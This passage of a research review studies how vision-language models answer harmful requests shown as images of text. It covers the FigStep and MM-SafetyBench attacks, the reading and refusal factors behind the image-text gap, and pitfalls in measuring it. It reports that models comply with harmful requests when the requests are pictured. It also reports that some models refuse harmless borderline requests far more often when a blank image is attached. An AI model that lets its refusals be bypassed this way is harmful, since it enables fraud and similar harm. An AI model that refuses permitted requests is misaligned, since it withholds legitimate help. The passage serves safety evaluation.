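# Harmful requests shown as images: how compliance varies with a model's reading skill, size and developer

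## Why putting a request in an image can change the answer

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to read receipts, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots, all of which require the model to recognise words in a picture. Users can therefore show the model an image of a request instead of typing it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building weapons, but some models that refuse a typed request answer it when the same words arrive in an image. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) brought this weakness to wide attention.

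The compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a substantively helpful answer. The image-text gap is the compliance rate for requests shown as images minus the rate for the same requests typed as text. A model that helps with 30% of requests as images and 5% as text has a gap of +25 percentage points. The gap varies widely between models, and it is not obvious whether it should grow or shrink as they get better at reading. The arguments on both sides depend on how a model processes images and how it learns to refuse.

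### How an image becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of computation to predict the next token. A screenshot contains no tokens, so most vision-language models have two extra components that convert the image into vectors the language model can process.

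An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes vectors that summarise what the patches show. A projector, usually a small neural network, then converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the size and kind that the language model accepts. The language model processes the visual tokens and the tokens of the typed message as one sequence, through the same layers. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from Microsoft, in which a projector joins an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, to an existing language model, Phi-4-Reasoning.

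The language model therefore receives a pictured sentence as a series of vectors, each representing a square of pixels, rather than as words. In Google's Gemma 4 family, each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels of the resized image, and the maximum number of tokens per image can be set from 70 to 1,120, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). This limit greatly affects how well the model reads. On a test of questions about infographics, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 88.4% with a limit of 1,120 tokens and 58.7% with a limit of 280. A safety test that shrinks its images can therefore make a model seem worse at reading than it is.

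### Adapted and natively multimodal models

Developers can add vision to a language model early or late. An adapted model gets it late, when the developer attaches an image encoder to a finished language model. This can take little training. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two language models with no vision of their own, by training only a projector of 50 million parameters. The language models' weights did not change, so they kept any tendency to refuse that earlier training had produced. It is uncertain whether visual tokens trigger that tendency in such a design.

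A natively multimodal model learns from images and text together from an early stage, while other vision-language models join parts that were trained separately. Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to compare the two approaches and found no inherent advantage in joining separate parts (*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, 2025). Most vision-language models were still built from separately trained parts in mid-2026, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), although *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a growing shift towards early integration in models such as Gemini, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5.

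Papers disagree about which models are native and which are adapted. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as adapted. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes both as native, because image features interact with the language model at some depth, not only at its input. Gemma 4 is labelled "natively multimodal", yet four of its five sizes use a separate vision encoder whose weights stay fixed during pretraining. Only the 12-billion-parameter version feeds image patches almost directly into the language model. Training history is a clearer test than architecture. By that test Qwen3-VL is adapted, because Alibaba's Qwen Team built it on existing Qwen3 language models.

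Architecture is also hard to separate from size. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) finds that, with a fixed amount of training data, introducing images early protects performance on text, while introducing them late favours vision. The visual advantage of waiting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large gets about half the benefit. If developers act on this, their larger models will more often be native ones, trained on images from early on, and differences between small and large models from different families will partly reflect how they were trained.

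### Where refusal comes from

A model's ability to read text in images and its tendency to refuse harmful requests have different origins. It learns to read such text mainly from very large training sets. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on more than two trillion tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the data included about 30 million collected samples for text recognition and about 30 million synthetic ones in additional languages.

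Models learn to refuse after pretraining, when developers train the language model on unsafe inputs (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, 2026). Traditionally, the model learns to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. OpenAI has moved to a variant that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits and penalises unsafe output according to its severity (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). A model trained this way may give a general, non-actionable answer where an older one would have declined, which is one reason why the refusal rate and the compliance rate need not add up to 100%.

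Most of the material for this training is typed text. D'Incà and colleagues note that unsafe examples combining images and words are much harder to collect, so vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training with images. The Microsoft model's training on images and text, for example, used about 202 billion tokens, of which 188.5 billion went to general instruction-following, including text recognition. Safety data was added only in the last stage, whose 12 billion tokens also included long documents and tasks involving several images. In Microsoft's automated safety evaluations, the finished model broke content policy in 1.4% of cases with text input and 4.5% with image input. The difference is suggestive, but the two evaluations may contain quite different requests, so it is not an image-text gap in the sense used above.

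How far refusal training covers images now varies by developer. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) distinguishes early models such as LLaVA-1.5, which took their safety almost entirely from the underlying language model, from later ones such as Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers added safety training after combining the vision and language components. The Microsoft model's safety data includes VLGuard, a dataset made for vision-language models, and Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures with words on them.

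### The same sentence, typed and pictured

Suppose a user types one sentence asking for help with a type of financial fraud, and the model declines. The user then opens a new conversation and sends the same sentence as an image, in black letters on white, with a neutral typed instruction to respond to the image. A person would see the same request in both conversations, but the model now receives the harmful content only as visual tokens. If it recognises the sentence and treats it like the typed version, it declines again. It may also recognise the sentence and answer it, or misread it and describe a picture of some text, which is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer.

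Tests with harmless material give good evidence that models do not always respond to legible text in an image as they do to the same text typed. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions in several forms. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94% correctly when the problem was typed, 40% when the problem was in an image with a typed instruction, and 31% when everything was in the image. Poor reading was not the cause, because the model got 95% right when it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcription as typed text. Sun and colleagues traced most of the loss to shorter answers, as models tended to skip the working when given images. InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast, scored 95% both when the problems were typed and when everything was in the image.

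The result shows that a model can read a text correctly and still behave differently because of the form the text came in, and that models of similar size differ in this. It doesn't show that a model that skips the steps of a calculation will also skip a refusal, which is a different failure.

Images of text should also be treated separately from photographs and generated scenes, although many safety tests mix them. A photograph of a weapon, for example, has no text to read. Li and colleagues paired a neutral typed instruction with an image of either a harmful scene or harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time with the scenes and 89% with the text. Results for one kind of image do not carry over to the other, so scenes are useful here only as a contrast.

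### Two expectations about better reading

One expectation, the delivery hypothesis, is that models comply with more harmful requests in images as they get better at reading. A model cannot act on words it cannot read. On this view, better reading lets it understand more harmful requests, but its refusal training used typed text and does not extend to visual tokens. Gong and colleagues likewise attributed the success of requests shown as images to deficient safety training for visual input. In the tests *MultiTrust* (2024) ran with dense text in images, weak readers such as InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 almost never refused but also never complied. More advanced models complied more often, which the study attributed to their stronger text recognition. However, GPT-4 with vision and Claude 3 stood out for refusing, so even then capable models differed in how they responded.

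The equivalence hypothesis makes the opposite prediction, that a model that reads well enough will treat a sentence in an image like a typed one, so its ordinary refusal training will apply. Li and colleagues use this to explain the high refusal rates they saw with images of text. They suggest that decoding the words reactivates the refusal mechanism the model learned from text. Ren and colleagues likewise concluded that built-in text recognition substantially strengthens resistance, but their figures do not consistently support this. Qwen2.5-VL failed to refuse 60% of pictured requests and InternVL 2.5 failed to refuse 22%, though both read accurately. LLaVA-1.5, which could not transcribe the words, failed to refuse 48%.

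A little arithmetic shows where the hypotheses part. Call a request misread if the model fails to read it or to understand it as a request, and assume that misread requests get no helpful answer. Then

compliance rate = (1 − misreading rate) × conditional compliance rate,

where the conditional compliance rate counts only the requests that the model understood. Take an invented model that complies with 5% of typed requests. It misreads 90% of pictured ones and complies with half of the rest, so its compliance rate for images is also 5% and the gap is zero. Now let its misreading rate fall to 10%. Under the delivery hypothesis the conditional rate stays at 50%, the compliance rate climbs to 45%, and the gap opens to 40 points. Under the equivalence hypothesis the conditional rate drops towards the typed rate of 5% as reading improves, and the gap stays close to zero.

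| | Delivery hypothesis | Equivalence hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | Little compliance and few refusals; gap near zero or negative | The same where nothing registers; a positive gap where the model catches the gist but not the wording |
| Strong readers | Positive gap that widens with reading skill | Gap near zero; refusals match those for typed requests |
| Larger models | Wider gap, if size improves reading | Narrower gap, if size improves reading |
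| Newer releases | Wider gap, unless developers add refusal training with images | Narrower gap, even without such training |

LLaVA-1.5 is relevant to the first row. Ren and colleagues found that its visual tokens lay close to words such as "illegal" and "method", although the model could not spell out the text. A model that partly reads a request may pick up its topic but not enough to recognise it as harmful. If so, compliance could rise with reading skill up to a point and then fall, and each hypothesis would hold over part of the range.

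A fall in refusals is also weak evidence of why the answer changed. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that refusal rates dropped considerably when harmful text moved into images, and attributes the drop to designs that combine separately trained parts. But the models it tested also struggled to read such images, so they may have refused less often partly because they missed the harmful requests.

The weak point of the equivalence hypothesis is its assumption that a model that can read words in an image will treat them like typed text. Standard training with images rewards the right text output, but it does not require the model's internal state after seeing a word to match its state after receiving the word as text. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) identifies poor matching of this kind as a critical reason why refusal fails to carry over to images. A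 model could therefore transcribe an image perfectly and still not refuse the request in it. The delivery hypothesis is also weak, because it treats recognising words as the main obstacle to acting on them. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found smaller models that detected the words well but were less affected by them. Its experiments used planted instructions to test manipulation of the model's output, not harmful requests as such.

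Model size is an imperfect proxy for reading skill. In the Gemma 4 family, each larger model scores higher on infographics, but when Aneja and colleagues ran a standard text-recognition test on Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 89.2 and the 32-billion one 88.5. Release date is a worse proxy, because newer models tend both to read better and to have had more safety training with images. The equivalence hypothesis predicts a gap that narrows from one release to the next, but so does the delivery hypothesis once developers have started to train refusal on images. Distinguishing between the two hypotheses requires either a comparison in which reading skill varies but safety training doesn't, or a conditional compliance rate for each model.

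## How the difference between text and image is measured

The image-text gap is calculated from two compliance rates, one for text and one for images. A model complies with a harmful request only if it reads the request, does not refuse it, and gives an answer that is at least somewhat useful. Each step can fail separately, so two models can have the same gap for different reasons.

### Three steps to a helpful answer

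Let R be the share of requests that a model reads correctly, which is 1 minus the misreading rate. Let F be the share of those requests that it refuses, and Q the share of its unrefused answers that really help. Out of 100 requests, the model reads 100 × R, leaves 100 × R × (1 − F) unrefused, and helps with a share Q of the remainder. Therefore

compliance rate = R × (1 − F) × Q.

The product of the last two factors, F and Q, is the conditional compliance rate. The formula still assumes that a misread request never gets a helpful answer, but the three steps need not be independent, because F and Q are each measured only on requests that passed the previous step.

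Take three invented models with Q = 0.8. All three read typed requests perfectly and refuse 95% of them, so each complies with 4% of typed requests. They differ in how they handle images:

| Invented model | R | F | Compliance rate | Refusal rate, all requests | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 0.30 | 0.20 | 19% | 6% | 94% |
| Strong reader, same F | 0.98 | 0.20 | 63% | 20% | 80% |
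| Strong reader, high F | 0.98 | 0.95 | 4% | 93% | 7% |

The gaps are +15 points, +59 points and about zero. Only reading improves between the first row and the second, and the compliance rate more than triples, as the delivery hypothesis predicts. The equivalence hypothesis predicts that F will rise along with R, as in the third row. The refusal rate alone is a poor guide, because the second model refuses three times as many requests as the first and also helps with three times as many.

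Q can also differ between text and images. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced a way to score answers by how much useful information they contain, found that rewording a request to get past a model's refusals also made the model noticeably worse at answering it. Putting a request in an image may have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues saw shorter answers when they put harmless problems into images, and if the same happened with harmful requests, Q would be lower. A model could then have a negative gap without refusing images more often than text.

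### Safe by accident

A low R makes a model look safe because the model gives no harmful answer to prompts it has not understood. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, call such a model "safe by accident". They wrote 400 prompts that pair a short typed sentence with a photograph, such as a question about drinking something and a picture of bleach. Human annotators sorted the answers of ten models that were current in August 2024. They labelled an answer safe by design if it recognised the danger, and safe by accident if it asked what the user meant, described the picture or misunderstood the question.

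Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 each gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts, but Qwen2-VL was safe by accident on 53% of all prompts and MiniCPM on only 9%. Excluding the accidentally safe answers, the unsafe rate is about 16% for Qwen2-VL and 8% for MiniCPM. Adjusted in the same way, the rate for Salesforce's xGen-MM, the least safe model, rises from 14% to 30%.

Röttger and colleagues consider it very plausible that the weaker models would give more unsafe answers if they understood more prompts. This extrapolates from the prompts those models did understand, which may not be typical of the rest. The three proprietary models understood most prompts and gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% on average, so models that understand more can also be safer, at least when they come from different developers.

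Two of the models also answered the same questions in typed form. MiniCPM's unsafe rate fell from 7.3% with photographs to 2.5% with typed text, and its safe-by-accident rate fell from 9.0% to 2.3%. The model understood less with photographs but still gave more unsafe answers, so poor understanding cannot explain the difference. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of prompts in both forms, although it misunderstood more of those with photographs. None of these images contained a written request, so the figures illustrate the method but do not measure the gap between a written request shown as an image and the same request typed.

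### Counting only the requests a model understood

The conditional compliance rate corrects for accidental safety by changing the denominator:

conditional compliance rate = helpful answers ÷ (all requests − misread requests).

Most studies use a judge model, a language model that labels the tested model's answers, to decide which requests the tested model misread. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies this rate to typed and pictured requests, uses GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 flags answers that only transcribe the image, repeat the prompt or make no sense, and its flags matched those of human experts in 96.3% of cases.

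A judge of this kind can detect a misreading only if the answer shows it, and a short refusal does not show how the model read the image. When Ren and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 Vision what text an image contained, it consistently declined, saying it could not provide someone's identity, although the image identified nobody. A judge that saw only such an answer could easily mistake it for a refusal of the harmful request.

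Suppose a model can read only 30 of 100 pictured requests, helps with 5 of those, and gives a standard refusal to the other 70. Its compliance rate on the requests it can read is 5 out of 30, or 17%. A judge that doesn't flag the 70 as unread will report 5%, and the model will seem to have recognised the danger in requests it couldn't read. Agreement with human experts doesn't rule out this error if the experts, like the judge, see only the answers.

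The opposite error can occur when a model reads a request but avoids it by describing the picture. The judge then wrongly flags a misreading, and the conditional rate comes out too high. Partial reading is even harder to classify, because a model that recognizes only the topic may give a fluent, general answer that looks like a cautious reply to the full request.

A researcher can test reading separately by showing the model the same image in a new conversation and asking only for a transcription. This test is imperfect because a model may refuse to transcribe harmful words, and one that can transcribe a sentence when asked may still overlook it when asked to do something else.

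### When every non-refusal counts as a success

Some studies search each answer for standard refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful attack. In the notation above, they report 1 − R × F instead of the true compliance rate, R × (1 − F) × Q. If F stays the same, better reading raises the true rate but lowers the reported one.

In the last column of the table of invented models, the weak reader appears to fail on 94% of requests, though it helps with only 19%. The strong reader with the same F appears safer at 80%, though it helps with 63%. A study that counted non-refusals as successes could therefore find that better readers are less vulnerable even if their safety training were the same. In a real example, Ren and colleagues separately labelled answers that neither refused nor complied. On pictured requests, these made up 84% of Llama 3.2 Vision's answers and only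 4% complied, so counting non-refusals would have given a success rate of 88%.

Testing a model with typed text is much like testing it with requests translated into languages it handles poorly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared scoring methods on such translated requests for three models. Keyword matching gave success rates of 92% to 100%, while a judge that scored usefulness gave 0% to 6%. The study had no independent labels for individual answers, so some of the difference may come from the judge's trouble with these languages. Still, because a confused reply is not a refusal, keyword matching cannot distinguish it from a helpful one.

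### What a blank image does

Turning a typed request into a pictured one moves the words into an image and also attaches an image where there was none before. If the responses differ, even a perfect judge cannot determine which change was responsible. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the second change alone by typing each request in full, once with no attachment and once with a blank white image. Every request in a condition came with the same file, so the image carried no information about what the user wanted.

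There were three main sets of 100 requests: neutral instructions, borderline requests that sound harmful but are not, and harmful requests. The borderline requests all concerned deception or harassment. The table gives the results in per cent, first without the blank image and then with it.

| Model | Refusal, neutral | Refusal, borderline but harmless | Compliance, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
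| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | not given | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

The first four models are proprietary and the other five are open-weight. Three of the proprietary models refused far more borderline requests when a blank image was attached, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. Refusals of neutral requests stayed almost the same except on Flash-Lite, so most of these models did not become more cautious in general. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the borderline test with 300 requests from ten categories, including privacy and self-harm, the increases were slightly larger, at 52 points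 for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Flash-Lite.

The blank image's effect varied among the open-weight models. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on borderline requests rose by about 30 points with the image in each of three separate runs, an increase similar to those of the proprietary models. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 showed no clear change. Compliance with harmful requests instead rose by 33 points on Pixtral and 39 points on LLaVA-1.5. In one exchange about phishing, the model gave a legal warning before answering the typed request alone, but began its answer immediately when the blank image was included.

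The color and size of a blank image affected how often models refused. Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL's was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. Longer input was not the cause, since about 2,300 tokens of typed filler left Qwen3-VL's refusal rate at 54%, while a blank image of the same token length raised it to 86%. Models may have learned in training that people attach images more often in risky situations, but a model that responded only to the presence of an attachment should treat all uninformative images alike.

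Telling the model to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals on the three affected proprietary models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the blank image had not affected, the instruction raised refusal of borderline requests from 15% to 47%. A similar instruction raised refusal even with no image attached.

### Model or service?

A company that offers a model through its own interface may filter requests before they reach the model, or filter the model's answers afterwards. These filters might treat images differently from text, and outside researchers couldn't distinguish their effect from the model's own behaviour.

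Zhang and colleagues checked this with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that they ran both on their own machines and through a commercial host, Amazon's Bedrock. Without an image, the model refused 6% of borderline requests through Bedrock and 5% on their own machines. With a blank image, the rates rose to 13% and 12%. Both increases were 7 points, so for this model the hosting service made no detectable difference.

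The test is less decisive for the other models because an effect of 7 points leaves little room for the two routes to differ, and the statistical margin on the comparison was up to 10 points. A large model-specific effect can occur without a company filter, since Qwen3-VL showed one on the researchers' own machines. It is unknown how much of the effect on Claude or GPT-4o mini came from the surrounding service.

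### Why a test needs three arms

These results mean that comparing a typed request with a pictured one can give a misleading answer even if every label is correct. A sound test needs three arms, or conditions: the typed request alone, the typed request with a blank image, and the image of the request with a neutral typed instruction. The gap then splits into two parts:

image-text gap = (image of text − typed with blank image) + (typed with blank image − typed alone),

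where each term is a compliance rate. The second bracket is the effect of attaching any image. The first is closer to what the two hypotheses are about, because both of its arms include an image and the main difference is where the harmful words are.

Using typed requests with a blank image as the baseline, instead of typed requests alone, can change the sign of a result. Pixtral complied with 48% of harmful requests typed alone and 81% typed with a blank image. If it complied with 70% of the same requests shown as images of text, that would be 22 points above the first baseline but 11 points below the second. Moving the words into the image would have lowered compliance, so the 22-point rise would not be evidence that pictured words escape the model's refusal training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 18% typed alone and 0% with a blank image, so a rate of 5% for images of text would be 13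 points below the first baseline and 5 points above the second.

Wang and colleagues found that a blank-image control raised compliance by only 2 points on average across models. Large effects in opposite directions on individual models could produce the same average, so the control has to be run on each model separately.

A blank image is also an imperfect match for an image of text. Zhang and colleagues tested an image containing one harmless sentence about a mountain landscape. It raised Claude's refusal of borderline requests by 60 points, while a blank image of the same size raised it by 32. On Flash-Lite the increases were 57 and 27 points, and on GPT-4o mini the two images had almost the same effect. Some models evidently become more cautious when they see any printed text, whatever it says. A stricter design would add a fourth arm that pairs the typed request with an image of harmless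 text of similar size and length.

### The choice of judge

These comparisons all depend on how the answers are labelled. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automatic judges label the same set of answers from two text-only models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For one type of attack, a human annotator found a negligible difference in success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier, which missed many answers to requests for misinformation, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7% because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

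The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When the same judgments of the same answers were counted on a five-point scale of harmfulness, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted. Two studies can therefore report different rates even if they use the same judge model.

Judges differ most in how many harmful answers they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. Recall is the share of truly harmful answers that a judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. A judge's count of harmful answers equals the true count times recall divided by precision. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so its count was about 17% too high. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall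 from 0.06 to 0.65. The count from the model with the lowest recall would be less than a tenth of the true count.

The answers that matter most for models that read poorly are also among the hardest to label. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six scoring methods with the same judge model and found that all of them did worse on difficult answers in which the model being tested did not refuse. Methods that divided the decision into smaller questions, such as whether the model refused and how specific its answer was, generally did better than those that asked for a single verdict. Answers to prompts with images are also hard to label. The best of the eight automatic judges that Röttger and colleagues tried identified 68% of the unsafe answers, and only 53% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

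If a judge is equally strict with answers to typed and pictured requests, much of its error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The measured difference can be misleading if the judge treats the two differently, for instance because models write shorter answers when they see an image. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in 100 answers that people had labelled. Their judge overstated refusal by 4.1 points for typed requests and by 7.8 points for requests with images. The difference of 3.8 points could easily be due to chance in so small a sample, but the uncertainty runs from about −8 to +16 points. An error in that range could explain a measured gap of 10 points, but not one of 40.

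### Repeated attempts and small samples

A compliance rate also depends on how many times a study makes each request. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Some studies ask once, while others ask many times and either count the request as a success if any answer is harmful or have a scoring model pick the most harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates measure different things and can't be validly compared.

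Repeating a request and counting any compliance as a success can greatly raise the measured rate. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with each request on each attempt, the rate is 5% after one attempt and about 40% after ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it always complies with 5 requests out of 100 and never with the others, the rate stays at 5% however often the researcher asks. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chances for individual requests changed greatly. Typed requests and requests shown as images should therefore get the same number of attempts at the same temperature.

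Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose its most likely words, doesn't remove all variation. Zhang and colleagues ran one set of typed requests three times on Qwen3-VL and got refusal rates of 51%, 54% and 53%. They therefore collected the arms of each comparison together and compared the answers request by request. This comparison depends only on the requests whose outcome changed. For example, GPT-4o mini's fall from 6% to 1% on harmful requests comes from five requests that all changed in the same direction. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about once in 16 tries, so the fall is weak evidence of a real effect.

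### Requests that already work as text

Finally, the gap depends on how the requests are worded. Many test sets contain requests already reworked to get past a model's refusals, for example by presenting them as fiction or code. If researchers developed that wording with typed text, it raises compliance with typed requests first and may be less effective in an image. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used six established ways of framing requests, both as typed text and as images.

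Suppose a model complies with 5% of plain requests when they are typed and 20% when they are shown as images, and that reworking the requests with a technique made for text raises these rates to 60% and 50%. The gap, image minus text, is +15 points for the plain requests and −10 points for the reworked ones. Both gaps are correct, but they measure different things. The first reflects how the model treats an ordinary request in an image, while the second reflects how well a text technique works in images. Comparing a plain typed request with an image whose layout has been refined to defeat refusals will tend to produce a positive gap, because the technique was made for images.

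Even a blank image can have a different effect depending on how the request is worded. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image lowered Qwen3-VL's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 17% to 7%. When they rewrote the requests as programming tasks, compliance rose from 63% to 73% with the image, but this rise was just short of statistical significance.

How a study selects its requests can determine the direction of the gap. If researchers keep only the requests that a model refused when typed, the typed compliance rate is zero by construction, so compliance can't be lower for images than for text. Some of those refusals will also have happened by chance, so the model would comply with a few of the same requests if researchers typed them again.

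## The first tests, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to the public. That November, two academic groups released tests of harmful requests shown as images, and later studies have cited and reused both. Their main results come from small open-weight models, most of them adapted from other models. Newer models had long replaced all of them by December 2026. In both tests, compliance rose sharply when the harmful words appeared in an image instead of the typed message, but both tests also changed more than the form of the request.

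### FigStep's results by model

Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics that OpenAI and Meta restrict in their usage policies. They put the 500 questions to six open-weight models, first as typed text and then using the FigStep method, which rewords the question, shows it in an image and adds a harmless typed instruction. They tried each version five times, judged the answers by hand, and counted the model as complying if any answer broke the policies. The table gives compliance rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

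| Model | Underlying language model | Typed | FigStep | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna 1.5 | 57.4 | 84.0 | +26.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 1.5 | 45.4 | 88.2 | +42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | Llama 2 Chat | 23.8 | 82.6 | +58.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | Vicuna | 50.6 | 68.0 | +17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | Vicuna | 83.4 | 85.2 | +1.8 |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 1.5 | 8.2 | 87.0 | +78.8 |
| Average | | 44.8 | 82.5 | +37.7 |

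The average of 82.5% became the study's best-known figure, but the gap in compliance between image and typed requests varies from 2 to 79 points across models. CogVLM has the widest gap, mainly because it handled typed questions badly. Gong and colleagues noticed that it often replied that the image did not mention the subject, although they had sent no image. Its low compliance with typed requests was therefore mostly accidental, and without CogVLM the average gap falls to 29 points. MiniGPT-4 13B has almost no gap because it already complied with 83% of typed requests, so using images could add little.

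The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 Chat gives the best evidence that a model can refuse harmful requests when they are typed but comply when they are shown as images. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat extensively to refuse such requests, and MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the projector and left Llama 2 Chat's weights unchanged. On seven of the ten topics, including malware, fraud and hate speech, this version complied with 5% of typed requests and 77% of FigStep requests.

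The other three topics are legal, financial and medical advice, with questions such as whether a headache might be a sign of a brain tumour. Few people would call an answer to that harmful in itself, and the model answered 67% of the questions on these topics when they were typed. Including these topics narrows the model's gap from 72 points to 59.

In both families with two sizes of the same language model, the 13B version complied with more FigStep requests than the 7B version, by 4 points in LLaVA and 17 in MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna. The gap between the compliance rates for image and typed requests widened from 27 to 43 points in LLaVA, mostly because the larger model complied with fewer typed requests. In MiniGPT-4 the gap narrowed from 17 to 2 points, because the larger model complied with far more typed requests. Better understanding may explain part of the rise in MiniGPT-4's image rate,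 since Gong and colleagues found that many of the smaller model's answers were meaningless or invented.

The rates also rose when a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. On a sample of 50 questions, a single attempt worked for 82% of questions on LLaVA 13B and for at most 60% on CogVLM and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. With five attempts, the rates were 92% for LLaVA 13B, 82% for CogVLM and 90% for MiniGPT-4.

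### The plain question in an image

FigStep rewords a question as well as turning it into an image, so the gaps in the table could come from either change or both. Gong and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in a smaller experiment with the same 50 questions and three models. The rates are again in per cent.

| Version of the request | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
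|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Plain question, in an image | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep wording, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| FigStep wording, in an image | 92 | 90 | 82 |

With the plain question, moving the words into an image lowered compliance on two of the three models and raised it on MiniGPT-4 by four questions out of 50. This is the closest the study comes to comparing the same sentence typed and shown as an image, and it gives no general support for the belief that harmful words get past refusals simply by being in an image.

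With the FigStep wording, all three models complied much more often with the image version than with the typed version. CogVLM's typed rate of zero is again weak evidence, given its trouble with text-only input, but the gaps of 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4 are large even for 50 questions. On these models, the image raised compliance only when combined with wording that drew the model into completing a task.

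Poor reading is an unlikely explanation for LLaVA's rate of 0% on plain questions in images, because the model read FigStep's images well enough to answer 92% of them. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question triggers refusal more easily than a request to complete something. If so, LLaVA's refusal training applied to some text in images, as the equivalence hypothesis predicts.

### MM-SafetyBench and the rise from 5% to 77%

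The other study from November 2023 used a larger set of questions and a looser definition of harm. In *Query-Relevant Images Jailbreak Large Multi-Modal Models*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced MM-SafetyBench, which contains 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. They made three images for each question: a generated picture of its key phrase, the phrase as text, and a combination of the two. GPT-4 judged the answers.

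This test puts only the key phrase in the image. The rest of the request stays in the typed message, reworded to refer to the image. The typed and pictured versions therefore differ in wording, and the model still receives part of the request as typed text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) adapted the benchmark by putting the whole instruction in the image.

Eight scenarios cover clearly harmful subjects such as malware and physical harm. The other five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. For these five, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if the model gave professional advice without a suitable disclaimer or did not decline a political question. The table shows simple averages over the scenarios in each group. Each cell gives the compliance rate in per cent, first for typed text and then for the key phrase shown as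 text in an image.

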